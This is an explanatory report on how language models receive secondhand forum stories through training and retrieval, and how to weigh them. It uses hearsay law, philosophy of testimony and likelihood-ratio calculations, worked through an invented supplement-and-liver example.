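# How Language Models Should Weigh Secondhand Stories from Web Forums

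## What a secondhand forum story is and how it reaches a model

A secondhand forum story is an account, posted in an online discussion, of something that happened to someone other than the poster. People tell such stories wherever they trade advice about health, money, work or products. Developers train large language models on text that includes many of them, and the assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, also fetch forum posts while answering questions. Such a story is usually only weak evidence about the world, and its strength depends on facts about its origin that the text may not contain.

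This report uses one invented example throughout. A user of a health forum writes that a friend's cousin took an herbal supplement for two weeks and lost liver function. The post includes the brand and dose, and describes the cousin's yellow eyes and night in the emergency room. Months later, another person asks an AI assistant whether the supplement is safe.

### Three claims in one post

The poster makes one claim outright, strongly implies a second, and leaves many readers believing a third:

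1. The event happened: the cousin took the supplement and lost liver function within two weeks.
2. The supplement caused the loss.
3. This is common among people who take the supplement.

Each needs different evidence. The cousin's medical records would largely settle the first. For the second, doctors would have to rule out viral hepatitis, alcohol and other drugs, and would want to know whether the liver recovered after the cousin stopped taking the capsules. No single case can establish the third, however well documented, because that requires knowing how many people took the supplement and how many of them fell ill. The post is an *anecdote*, a report of one case with no count of comparable cases, so it offers almost no evidence about frequency.

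A cluster of liver injuries in Hawaii in 2013 shows how much work it takes to get from one claim to the next. Clinicians told the state health department about seven patients with severe hepatitis who had all taken the same weight-loss supplement, OxyElite Pro. Their reports were stronger evidence than a forum post because doctors had examined the patients. Investigators still had to look for other causes and search for more cases, and by October they had found 29 patients, 24 of whom had taken the product.

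Conversely, the supplement could damage livers even if someone invented the cousin. Rejecting the story therefore doesn't give a model grounds for calling the supplement safe.

### Firsthand, secondhand and anonymous reports

A firsthand report comes from the *original observer*, the person who saw or lived through the event. A *secondhand report* comes from someone who did not observe the event and is passing on another person's account. In the example, the cousin told the friend, the friend told the poster, and the poster shared it on the forum. The friend and the poster are *relays*, people who pass on a report without adding an observation of their own. Here, "secondhand" covers a chain with any number of relays.

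People often confuse secondhand stories with anonymous ones. A nurse who describes her own jaundice under a pseudonym gives an anonymous firsthand report, while a newspaper columnist who repeats a neighbour's story under a byline gives a secondhand one with a name on it. Each retelling adds a chance of distortion. Anonymity removes some or all of the reader's means of judging the author's knowledge and motives, depending on whether the account has ten years of posts or was created that morning. The supplement post has both weaknesses, since nobody can identify the poster and the poster didn't witness what the post describes.

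### The route through training

The post can reach a model in two ways, which differ in what happens to its source.

In training, a developer collects a very large body of text and splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual text a little more probable. Training on the supplement post makes words about liver damage slightly more likely after the supplement's name, but the finished model doesn't store the post as a file.

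The text also included the poster's username, the date and the words "my friend's cousin", but nothing in this procedure ties them to the claim, and the model usually cannot recover them afterwards. The result is an *absorbed claim*, one that a model learned in training and can state without the source text in its context. An assistant may tell a user that the supplement can harm the liver in the same tone whether the claim came from a toxicology paper or from a hundred retellings of one post.

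Forums have shaped training data since the early models, at first indirectly. For GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three "karma" (roughly, net upvotes). Reddit votes thus served as a quality filter, but the collection contained the linked pages, not the Reddit discussions. A larger version made up about a fifth of GPT-3's training mix a year later.

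Google and OpenAI each gained direct access to Reddit's content through licensing deals in 2024. Google's deal, estimated at $60 million a year, lets it crawl the forums for AI development, according to TMTPost's *Reddit跌超10%，据报考虑终止谷歌对其平台的访问权限*, a Chinese news report of July 2026. TMTPost also relayed reports that Reddit was considering ending Google's access while the two negotiated a renewal. In August 2026 Reddit announced no new licensing agreements, which disappointed investors, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Reddit also plans to close its old public data interface in March 2027 while keeping existing agreements, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). These changes mean that new forum text will increasingly reach developers by contract, though they do not remove what models have already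 absorbed. The leading developers do not publish the make-up of their training data, so outsiders cannot say what share of it is forum text today.

### The route through retrieval

*Retrieval* means fetching documents when a user asks a question and placing them in the model's prompt, the text it works from when it answers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The system rewrites the user's question as search queries, a search engine returns candidate pages, a ranking component scores them for relevance and credibility, and the language model writes an answer from the remaining passages.

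When a forum post is in the prompt, the forum's name, the page's address and the words "my friend's cousin" can be there too, so the model has what it needs to treat the post as a relayed report. The person asking may not learn that it is one. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, put 10,000 questions drawn from 20 advice and support communities to Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search feature, three times each. First-person singular words made up 3.3% of the words in the comments that the system quoted and 0.06% of the words in its answers. An account of what happened to one person came out as general advice. Comments that recounted experience were also less likely to make it into an answer at all. The study counted pronouns and did not look at secondhand stories separately, but "my friend's cousin" also begins with a first-person singular word, so it would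 probably fare no better.

In practice the two routes mix, and a citation does not show which one a statement took, so a reader cannot tell from the footnote alone why an assistant warned against the supplement. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter*, collected Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, for 3,611 health questions. They estimate that the cited pages supported about 57% of the cited statements they could check, with a wide margin of error (45% to 69%). Overviews without citations scored about as well against physicians' criteria as overviews with them. The answers may rest mostly on the model's weights, or the system may write first and find matching pages afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. They also could not retrieve social media threads, so their estimate is weak evidence about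 forum citations.

Often an answer has no footnote because the assistant never searched the web. When Goyal and colleagues let each model decide whether to search, GPT-4o-mini did so for 3.6% of the advice questions and GPT-5 for 20%, so most of their answers came from the weights alone. Both models are old, and newer ones may search more.

### How often assistants cite forums

Published figures for Reddit's share of AI citations in 2026 range from zero to 40%. The top figure comes from *The 50 Subreddits AI Engines Cite Most*, published by the public-relations site Everything-PR. Many of the others come from marketing firms that advise clients on how to appear in AI answers and that count citations on questions that interest those clients.

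The best count for health questions like the one about the supplement comes from an independent study, *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), by a team based at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard. In June and July 2026, trained annotators put 20 English mental health questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview. Forums, social networks and video sites together received 3.0% of nearly 11,000 citations. Their share was highest in Google's AI Overview, at 8.2%, but YouTube accounted for 7.7 points, leaving about half a point for Reddit and everything else in the category. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) found a similar pattern in ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, where over 75% of the 615 sources cited for 100 consumer health questions belonged to established institutions.

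Broader questions bring more forum citations. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University asked ten AI search products about consumer goods, technical matters, news and personal experience. Reddit accounted for 572 of the 17,211 citations (3.3%). All 572 came from four of the products, and Reddit was the most-cited site on Google's AI search and on Grok. Goyal and colleagues found a much smaller share with their advice questions, just 18 of 4,932 citations (0.4%) by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.

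Some of the disagreement is about what to count. *AI Chatbots Cite Reddit 17-44% of the Time in Browsers*, a summary of a study by Anthony Lee, reports that assistants cited Reddit in 17 to 44% of their answers to product questions in a browser. Reddit's share of citations will be much lower than its share of answers. If every answer cites ten pages and one is from Reddit, Reddit appears in 100% of answers but receives 10% of citations. In the same study, ChatGPT and Perplexity never cited Reddit when Lee used their APIs, so how an assistant is accessed also matters a good deal.

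Reddit's share of citations also varies by product and date. In January 2026, the marketing firm Tinuiti's *AI Citation Trends Report* put Reddit at more than 5% of ChatGPT's citations and 0.1% of Gemini's. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported that the tracking company Promptwatch had measured a fall in Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search citations, from 3.83% in late July and early August 2026 to 0.52% in mid-August, though Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection might be the cause.

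Forum text can reach a model even if the model rarely cites it. *No, AI doesn't prefer Reddit. Search does*, by the search-marketing firm Dejan, found Reddit pages among the candidate sources in 76% of the searches it ran through OpenAI's models, which cited only 0.6% of those pages. It found no Reddit citations by Anthropic's models. Dejan's questions lean towards its clients' interests, and a candidate page need not have influenced the answer. Still, checking only an assistant's visible citations will miss whatever the uncited pages contributed, along with everything the model absorbed in training.

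### Four terms for weighing a story

The numbers here are invented.

*Credence* is the probability that a person or model gives to a claim. A credence of 0.02 that the supplement injured the cousin means two chances in a hundred.

A *base rate* is how common something is in the relevant population, before anyone considers the particular case. Suppose 1 adult in 10,000 suffers a serious liver injury each year from all causes. If a million people take the supplement all year, about a hundred of them will have such an injury even if the supplement has no effect on the liver, and some of them will have friends who post on forums.

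The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If a post like this one would appear with probability 0.6 when the supplement harms livers and 0.3 when it does not, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the post is no evidence either way. Multiplying the earlier odds of the claim by the ratio gives the new odds, so the ratio measures how much weight the story should get.

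*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. A model that gives 70% to each of a hundred claims is well calibrated at that level if about 70 of them are true. Judging calibration requires many answers.

### Believing too much and dismissing too much

After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, Reddit users suggested that a missing student, Sunil Tripathi, was one of the suspects. Others passed on a claim that the police had named him over the radio, and so many people repeated it that it soon looked confirmed. Tripathi had nothing to do with the attack. His family, who were still searching for him, received many hostile messages, and Reddit later apologised. A model that made the same mistake would treat a much-repeated story about a prescription drug as established fact, and a patient might stop taking a medicine that was helping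 them.

Dismissing such stories outright is the opposite error, and it can last longer because it looks like rigour. *First Do No Harm* (2020), the report of an independent review for the British government led by Julia Cumberlege, describes how clinicians dismissed women's accounts of severe pain after pelvic mesh surgery, in some cases for years, while surgeons went on implanting the mesh. Those accounts were firsthand. A story about a friend's cousin deserves less weight, but it still deserves some, if only because it may lead back to someone who was there. Suppose the person asking about the supplement has been taking it for ten days and mentions dark urine. If an assistant replies only that internet anecdotes prove nothing, the reply is true, but the person may put off seeing a doctor because of it.

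## Tracing who saw what, with the law of hearsay as a guide

Courts have spent centuries deciding how to treat stories whose original observer is absent. In law, *hearsay* is a statement made outside the hearing and offered by a party to prove that its content is true. Lawyers call the person who made the statement the *declarant*. The rules on hearsay are complicated and unpopular, but they are useful for tracing a story back to someone who was there.

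At Sir Walter Raleigh's trial for treason in 1603, a boat pilot named Dyer testified that a man in Lisbon had told him that Raleigh and Lord Cobham would cut King James's throat. Dyer could be questioned in court about what he had heard, but nobody could ask the man in Lisbon how he knew. The Crown also relied on a confession by Cobham but refused to produce him, though he was imprisoned nearby. *Testing Tribe's Triangle* (Sevier, 2015) recounts that the jury convicted Raleigh in under fifteen minutes.

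An ordinary witness swears an oath, speaks in front of the judge and jury, and answers the other side's questions. An absent declarant does none of this, and the lack of questioning is usually the most serious problem. If the cousin testified, a lawyer would ask what else the cousin was taking, when the yellow eyes first appeared, and who decided that the supplement was to blame, but none of this information is in the supplement post.

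### Four ways a report can be wrong

Edmund Morgan's article *Hearsay Dangers and the Application of the Hearsay Concept* (1948) is the classic account of what such questioning can expose: faulty perception, faulty memory, insincerity and ambiguous wording. Laurence Tribe's *Triangulating Hearsay* (1974) sorts these faults by the inference they affect. A listener infers from the declarant's words what the declarant believed, then infers from that belief what happened. Ambiguity and insincerity can make the first inference wrong, while faulty memory and faulty perception can make the second wrong.

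Perception is a bigger problem for the supplement post than it looks. The cousin could see yellow eyes in a mirror but must have learned about liver function from a doctor or a laboratory report, so the chain has a link that the poster never mentions. No one in the chain perceived the supplement causing either problem.

The "two weeks" depends on the cousin's memory. People who fall ill look back for a cause, and a cousin who settled on the capsules may have forgotten a course of antibiotics the month before. Anyone in the chain could also have been insincere. The cousin may have preferred blaming a supplement to admitting heavy drinking, and the poster may sell a rival product or have made the whole thing up. The wording is ambiguous too, since "lost liver function" could describe a raised enzyme on a routine blood test or a failure that required a transplant.

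The friend and the poster can also mishear, forget, lie or express themselves badly. Since each of the three people can fail in these four ways, the story can go wrong in twelve places, even without counting the doctor. Checking one of the relays helps less than it seems to. If the friend turns out to be honest and to have an excellent memory, that shows what the cousin said, but not whether the cousin's account of their liver is true.

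In a footnote, Tribe considers the objection that someone could ignore the declarant's mind and ask only how often events of this kind accompany statements of this kind. That comes close to a likelihood ratio, and it may suit a language model better than guessing at a stranger's beliefs. Tribe replies that the frequency still depends on the declarant's eyesight, honesty and use of words. So even someone who wants only the frequency needs to trace the source.

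### The American rules

The *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024), which govern trials in US federal courts, cover hearsay in Rules 801 to 807. Under Rule 801, whether a statement is hearsay depends partly on why a party offers it. If a patient sues the manufacturer and offers the supplement post to prove that the capsules injured the cousin, the post is hearsay. If the patient offers it only to show that complaints were circulating before the company added a warning, it isn't hearsay, because the post is evidence of that whether or not its story is true. Rule 801 also exempts an opposing party's own statements, so the patient could use the company's internal email about liver complaints against the company.

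Rule 802 excludes hearsay unless another rule or a federal statute allows it. Rule 803 lists exceptions that apply whether or not the declarant is available to testify. Rule 804 adds a few for declarants who are unavailable, including one for statements that damage the declarant's interests. Similarly, a supplement seller who admits that the product hurt a customer is more believable because the admission goes against the seller's interests. Rule 806 allows the other side to attack an absent declarant's credibility as if the declarant had testified. On a forum, the nearest equivalent is reading the account's older posts.

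Each of the exceptions below rests on a theory about which danger the circumstances reduce.

| Exception | Main condition | Danger it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Present sense impression, Rule 803(1) | The declarant describes an event during it or immediately afterwards | Faulty memory, insincerity |
| Excited utterance, Rule 803(2) | The declarant speaks about a startling event while still under its stress | Insincerity |
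| Statement for medical diagnosis or treatment, Rule 803(4) | The declarant describes symptoms, history or their general cause in order to get care | Insincerity |
| Business record, Rule 803(6) | Someone with knowledge supplies the information at about the time, and the organisation routinely keeps such records | Faulty memory, careless error, insincerity |
| Residual exception, Rule 807 | The judge finds sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and the party cannot reasonably obtain better evidence | Whichever matters in the case |

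Psychologists have tested parts of these theories, with mixed results. The memory claim behind the present sense impression has the best support. In an experiment in *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence* (Kovera, Park and Penrod, 1992), a person interviewed one day after watching a film scene recalled 30 details correctly, another interviewed after two days recalled 20, and a third interviewed after a week recalled 11. Only one person was interviewed at each delay, so some of the gap may come from differences between people. The theory's other claim, that nobody can invent a lie so fast, looks wrong. *Evidence-Based Hearsay* (Sevier, 2023) cites research in which people lied spontaneously and quickly, though Sevier warns that studies of the exceptions are few and need cautious reading.

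The stress behind an excited utterance might make lying harder, but it can also narrow what the speaker notices. Sevier cites a study of visitors to the London Dungeon, a horror attraction, in which high arousal went with poorer recall of what they had seen, and a later experiment that found no robust harm to identification. A forum post written in panic from a hospital corridor therefore deserves some credit because it was written soon after the event, but little extra because the writer was upset.

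Patients have a reason to tell doctors the truth, since a wrong history can bring the wrong treatment. But patients also report lying to doctors, and some confide more readily in a hairdresser or personal trainer. This evidence is thin, since part of it comes from a survey by the appointment-booking company Zocdoc. The exception is probably most reliable for facts that aren't embarrassing. The cousin would have little reason to hide the supplement from an emergency doctor, but more reason to hide the drinking.

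The case for admitting business records rests on routine and on an organisation's need for accurate files, so experiments on lying or stress have little bearing on it. But staff may copy an early mistake from one note to the next. The residual exception does not rely on a theory of human behaviour that could be tested. The judge considers all the circumstances, including any corroboration, so this exception is the American rule closest to what a model should do with a forum post.

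### Every link has to qualify

Under Rule 805, a statement that contains another statement is admissible only if each falls under an exception to the hearsay rule. Suppose the cousin told a triage nurse about the capsules and the nurse typed it into the hospital record. The cousin's words qualify as a statement made for medical treatment and the nurse's entry qualifies as a business record, so a court could admit both.

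The supplement post fails because each link in the chain needs its own hearsay exception. If the cousin phoned the friend from the ambulance, that call might count as an excited utterance, but the friend's later conversation with the poster fits no exception, and neither does the post. The forum company's server logs are business records, but they prove only that an account published the text at a certain minute.

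The rule is too strict to copy, since a model that followed it would discard nearly everything on a forum. Checking each link separately is still worthwhile, because one reliable link doesn't make the whole chain reliable. For example, a post may accurately quote a hospital letter that is reliable about a blood test but only repeats the patient's own guess about the cause.

### Weighing instead of excluding

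In civil cases in England and Wales, the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* stops courts from excluding evidence merely because it is hearsay, however many people have passed it on. The judge admits it and decides how much weight to give it. In a civil claim against the manufacturer, an American judge would probably exclude the supplement post, while an English judge would admit it but might give it almost no weight. The two approaches differ more over better evidence, such as a detailed account from the cousin's sister, who sat in on the consultation, because an American court may exclude that account altogether.

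The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Law Sheet No.4 Hearsay Evidence* (2014) advises coroners that even a document by an unknown author may carry considerable weight in all the circumstances, and that false motives may make other evidence dangerous to rely on. Hearsay can also be worth following up when it proves nothing. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells its inspectors not to let the hearsay rule deter them from gathering such evidence, because it may help an investigation in other ways.

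Section 4 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* requires judges to consider any circumstance that bears on reliability, including six that it lists without ranking. The checklist below opens with a question taken from Tribe, then turns those six into questions about a forum post. The first questions identify the people whom the later ones are about.

1. Who was in a position to observe each claim? For the supplement post, the cousin could observe the yellow eyes, a laboratory could measure liver function, and nobody observed causation.
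2. How many people passed the account on? The statutory factor is "multiple hearsay". Here there are at least three statements: cousin to friend, friend to poster, poster to forum.
3. When did the observer first describe the event? The Act favours statements made at the time. A message from the emergency room would be better than a recollection at a wedding a year later, and the poster does not mention which it was.
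4. Did anyone involved have a motive to conceal or misrepresent something? This applies to the cousin and the friend as much as to the poster.
5. Did anyone edit the account, write it with someone else or produce it for a particular purpose? A post written to recruit claimants for a lawsuit deserves more suspicion than a reply to a worried stranger. A chatbot may also have rewritten the post and made it sound more certain.
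6. Could the poster reasonably have brought in the observer or a record? The cousin might have been willing to join the thread, or to share a discharge letter with the name covered.
7. Does the manner of telling get in the way of checking? Cropped screenshots, deleted questions and a refusal to name the product all count against a story.

Most of these questions will have no answer for most posts, and a missing answer should not count as a bad one. A party to a lawsuit who fails to call an available witness invites suspicion because they had every reason to do so. Someone chatting on a health forum had no such reason, and probably never thought to ask the cousin for paperwork. But if another user asks for details and the poster becomes evasive, question 7 applies.

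The law professor Eleanor Swift has criticised the American hearsay exceptions for a related failing. *The Mystery of the Available Declarant* summarises her argument that the exceptions admit some hearsay without giving the jury the background it needs to judge the speaker's candour, meaning, perception and memory. Similarly, a post can fit a respectable category, such as "patient describes symptoms", without giving the reader any way to judge the patient. A model that gave each type of post a fixed weight would have the same problem.

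### Whether people discount hearsay

Excluding evidence makes most sense if the people who would hear it cannot discount it properly. Psychologists began testing this on mock jurors in the early 1990s. Nearly all their results suggest that people give hearsay less weight than direct testimony, but it is much less clear whether they give it the right weight.

Kovera and colleagues describe an early experiment from a 1990 conference paper by Miene, Park, Borgida and Anderson. It used a videotaped trial with four versions of the evidence: circumstantial evidence alone, the same with a hearsay witness, the same with an eyewitness, or everything together. The hearsay witness and the eyewitness gave nearly the same facts. Jurors convicted less often after the hearsay witness than after the eyewitness, and adding the hearsay witness to the circumstantial evidence did not significantly change the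 conviction rate. The researchers thought jurors might give hearsay too little weight. Miene, Park and Borgida also published on this question in *Juror Decision Making and the Evaluation of Hearsay Evidence* (1992).

Kovera and colleagues tested whether jurors can tell accurate relays, people who repeat an eyewitness's account, from inaccurate ones. Three graduate students watched scenes from the film *Anatomy of a Murder* and gave interviews after a day, two days or a week. Six more students each watched a recording of one interview and answered the same questions, some after a day and some after a week. The relays who waited a day got 13 details right on average, while those who waited a week averaged fewer than 5. Then 162 undergraduates judged a misconduct hearing against a lawyer. Thirty-two of them saw only an eyewitness, and the rest saw an eyewitness and a relay.

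In a comparison that used only about 40 of the undergraduates, they rated the accuracy of eyewitnesses at 5.4 and of relays at 4.2. They also rated the one-day relays as more accurate than the one-week relays (4.7 against 3.5), although nobody had told them about the delays. But their accuracy ratings did not differ reliably between the eyewitness who recalled 30 details and the one who recalled 11. None of this affected the verdicts. The result rests on only a handful of student witnesses, but if it holds more widely, readers may be fairly good at noticing a vague retelling and poor at noticing when a confident eyewitness is wrong.

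Sevier's 2015 article contains two more tests. In one, 687 people read about a theft from a music shop, in which a bystander repeated the manager's identification of the thief. Some readers learned of a flaw in the bystander, such as loud music in his earphones. Others learned of a flaw in the absent manager, such as having left his glasses on the counter. On a seven-point scale, belief in the defendant's guilt averaged 4.5 with no flaw, 3.9 with a flaw in the manager only, 3.6 with a flaw in the bystander only and 3.1 with both. Readers also found the defendant no more likely to be guilty when the manager had shouted the accusation than when he had made it calmly, so they seem not to share the law's view that excited utterances are more reliable. But the experimenters told readers about the flaws, and forum posters rarely mention such flaws in the original observer.

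In the other test, 149 people read about a convenience-store theft that a stock boy had seen. The witness who testified was the stock boy, the manager he told, the owner the manager told, or a co-owner the owner told. Average belief in guilt fell from 5.5 for the stock boy to 4.3, 3.2 and 2.5 for the others, though the last drop was only marginally significant. Sevier's regression implies conviction rates of about 72%, 57%, 45% and 21%. The co-owner's version contains three out-of-court statements, as many as the supplement post. When Sevier repeated the design in 2023 with 156 people, ratings of the evidence again fell at each step, from 4.1 to 3.2, 2.9 and 2.2.

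People also care why the observer is missing. In another of the 2023 experiments, 118 participants rated the strength of an identification at an average of 5.5 when the eyewitness testified, 4.7 when the eyewitness had died and an emergency operator repeated the call, and 3.8 when the prosecutor was shielding a weak eyewitness from questions. Sevier's earlier article *Omission Suspicion* found that jurors discount hearsay more when the lawyer's reason for using it looks suspicious.

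Sevier's experiments support the claim that people discount hearsay in the right direction when the chain is spelled out for them, which is narrower than Sevier's conclusion that jurors are competent with hearsay. There was no real thief, so nobody can work out the correct rating. A jury that halves the weight of a manager's account is right only if managers garble such accounts about half the time. Jurors also miss distortion that happens out of sight, for example when an interviewer's leading question produces a child's "spontaneous" accusation. The friend may have asked the cousin a similarly leading question, such as "Was it those capsules?"

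Outside court, people sometimes believe secondhand reports more readily than firsthand ones. *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) describes an analysis of 2 million reports by employees between 2004 and 2017. Managers were nearly twice as likely to substantiate secondhand reports of misconduct as firsthand ones, even though they claimed to trust firsthand reports more. They saw people who passed on a story as helpful and assumed those people had checked it. The managers may have been right, since an employee may only bother to report a colleague's story if it seems solid. Someone who repeats a story on a forum can seem just as disinterested, but posting an unchecked story about a supplement takes almost no effort.

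### Where a model differs from a court

The hearsay rule assumes an opponent who has a reason to attack the evidence. An assistant has no such opponent when it answers a question about a supplement using a forum post about the poster's cousin. It can do some of the testing itself by looking for the cousin's own account or asking the user what they are taking. Other forum users sometimes test the story too, by asking what else the cousin took. Their questions are worth reading even if the poster never replies.

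Fairness to the accused is another purpose of the rule, and for the public it may be the main one. Sevier gave 122 people a version of Raleigh's trial. Of those unhappy with a hearsay trial, 65.5% gave unfairness as the main reason, ahead of doubts about accuracy. Sevier therefore proposes excluding only hearsay that accuses someone of wrongdoing. In a pilot study, 124 people regarded accusatory hearsay as less legitimate than mobile-phone records. Phone records differ from a brother-in-law's accusation in many other ways, so the pilot is weak support for the proposal. Treating accusations differently from other hearsay still makes sense for a model. If the poster had blamed a named surgeon instead of a brand of capsules, a wrong answer could ruin a person who had no chance to reply, as the accusations against Sunil Tripathi showed.

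In a jury trial, the judge can examine a statement and keep it from the jury. A developer can do the same in retrieval by having a separate program remove a page before the answering model reads it. Without that program, the model has already read a post when it decides whether to rely on it, like a juror told to forget what a witness just said. Sevier describes the evidence on whether jurors can do that as mixed.

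Exclusion is even more limited in training, because a developer can drop forum pages from the data beforehand, but no one can later object to a particular post and have the model disregard it. The checklist also fails for a claim learned in training, since the model usually has no record of where the claim came from. To answer the checklist's questions, the assistant has to find a source.

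## Working out how far a secondhand report should move a belief

After tracing the supplement post as far as it can, an assistant still has to decide how much to believe it. A court can avoid that decision by excluding a statement, but anyone who has read the post ends up giving it some credence. In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky separates what a court should accept as evidence from what a person should believe. In his example, a police commissioner tells a friend in confidence who runs the city's organised crime. No court should jail the man on that alone, but the friend would be foolish to insult him, because a commissioner is much more likely to say this about a real crime boss than about anyone else.

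Courts are stricter than the commissioner's friend for a practical reason. If they jailed people on a commissioner's word, commissioners would start to abuse the power and real crime bosses would hide better, so the word would become less reliable. One reader of the essay pointed out that a statement's credibility therefore depends partly on what the speaker gains from it. Another answered that lying in court is also riskier, since perjury is a crime. An assistant with millions of users is more like the court than the friend, because relying on forum posts could change what people post. At present a stranger on a health forum gains little by inventing a story about a cousin. If such assistants began repeating these posts, a rival manufacturer could gain a great deal by faking them, and the worst penalty would usually be a banned account.

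### Whether to start from trust

A reader who knows nothing about the poster has to decide whether to trust a stranger's report. David Hume, writing in the 1740s, thought that people trust testimony because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. He called reasoning from testimony "even necessary to human life" (quoted in Gelfert's *Testimony*, 2018). Thomas Reid thought that trust comes before such experience. He held that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe one another and to notice when a speaker doesn't deserve belief, so believing a stranger is reasonable until a reason for doubt turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* groups many later positions as descendants of these two.

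On Hume's view, we should believe the supplement post only as far as similar posts have proved right before, and nobody has recorded how often they have. C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that nobody could compile such a record for testimony in general. Most people check almost nothing of what they hear about history or medicine, and when they do, they usually rely on someone else's word. A language model is in an even worse position, because nearly everything it learned from text is testimony, including the toxicology papers it might use to check a forum post. It could therefore hardly begin to prove testimony reliable without relying on other testimony.

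Elizabeth Fricker makes a more modest demand, that the hearer have a positive reason to trust this speaker on this occasion. Her test case is close to the supplement post: a reader comes across a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. Reid's rule seems to allow belief, since the reader has no reason for doubt, and critics take this as proof that the rule makes people gullible. Reid's defenders reply with a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel and seems entitled to believe the answer. The philosopher Kenyon, defending Fricker's side, answers that context can give the traveller a positive reason for trust, since a passer-by usually has nothing to gain from misdirecting a tourist. A health forum offers less reassurance because anyone can join it, including people who sell supplements.

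Jennifer Lackey (2008) argues that a belief based on testimony is justified only if the speaker is in fact reliable and the hearer has enough reason that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. A reader of the supplement post could therefore reason without error and still lack a justified belief because the poster was careless. Lackey also argues that people can pass on knowledge they don't have. A creationist teacher who tells pupils what the textbook says about human evolution gives them knowledge that the teacher rejects. Likewise, the poster has to repeat the cousin's account correctly but doesn't have to believe it.

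These theories probably disagree less about the supplement post than they do about the stranger in the street. A follower of Reid already has reason to doubt the post, because health forums attract advertisers and jokers. Most posters have no motive to invent a sick cousin, though, which gives a follower of Fricker a little reason to believe it. Both would end up somewhere between belief and dismissal, and they would need probabilities to work out where.

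### The likelihood ratio of one report

It helps to begin with the cousin's own account and a narrow question. The cousin went to hospital with yellow eyes. Suppose that 5% of such patients have lost liver function and the rest have something milder, and that the cousin then tells a friend, "I lost liver function." The *hit rate*, h, is the probability that the cousin would say this if it were true. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the probability that the cousin would say it if it were false, perhaps after misunderstanding a doctor. The likelihood ratio of the report is h divided by f, so:

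new odds = prior odds × h / f

If 90% of people who have lost liver function say so (h = 0.9), and 10% of those who haven't also say so (f = 0.1), the ratio h/f is 9. The prior odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 0.474, which is a probability of 32%. Counting patients shows why the probability is this low. Of 1,000 people with yellow eyes, 50 have lost liver function, and 45 of them say so. Of the other 950, 95 wrongly say so. In total, 140 people tell the same story, and it is true for 45 of them, or 32%.

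The two rates come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people perceive something from how ready they are to report it. The psychologist David Schum spent much of his career applying it to witnesses. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), point out that a poor observer who is reluctant to speak can provide evidence as strong as that of a sharp observer who is eager to. *Decomposition of Judgments about Hearsay Evidence* (2011) quotes a summary of Schum's later work with Peter Tillers, which divides the credibility of both the original speaker and the person repeating the statement into observational sensitivity, objectivity and veracity. A cousin who was already convinced that supplements are poison might see well and be completely honest but not be objective.

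Lowering f raises the credence far more than raising h does. If the cousin's hit rate rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the ratio goes from 9 to 9.9 and the credence from 32% to 34%. If the false-alarm rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the ratio goes to 90 and the credence to 83%. People who defend a story usually argue about h ("that's exactly what liver failure looks like"), but it is more useful to ask how often people would tell the same story if it were false.

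### What each retelling costs

Now the friend tells the poster. Let r be the probability that the friend says "lost liver function" if the cousin said it, and s the probability that the friend says it if the cousin said something milder. The friend's version can arise in two ways. Either the cousin said it and the friend repeated it, or the cousin said something else and the friend turned it into this. Adding the two gives the rates for the retold report:

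h′ = h·r + (1 − h)·s

f′ = f·r + (1 − f)·s

The same step applies to the poster's version, with h′ and f′ in place of h and f. The table uses 0.9 and 0.1 at every link.

| Who is speaking | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cousin | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 32% |
| The friend | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.56 | 19% |
| The poster | 0.756 | 0.244 | 3.10 | 14% |

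Each relay multiplies the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by r − s, which is 0.8 here. After ten relays, the ratio of the two rates is about 1.2 and the credence is just under 6%. As long as relays are more likely to tell the story when they have heard it than when they haven't, the credence falls towards the base rate but never below it, so hearing a story at tenth hand is not evidence against it.

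Schum and others call this kind of reasoning *cascaded inference*, because each conclusion becomes evidence for the next. The law professor Richard Friedman's *Route Analysis of Credibility and Hearsay* (1987) maps the routes by which a statement could have come about, including some where the reported event happened and some where it didn't, and compares their probabilities. The two-part sums above are very short route analyses.

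Schum and Martin found that a chain of this kind cannot be stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is. Even if hospital records proved that the cousin never gets such things wrong, the post's ratio would rise only from 3.10 to 4.56 with the same two relays. To get stronger evidence, a reader has to bypass the relays, for example by finding the cousin's own post.

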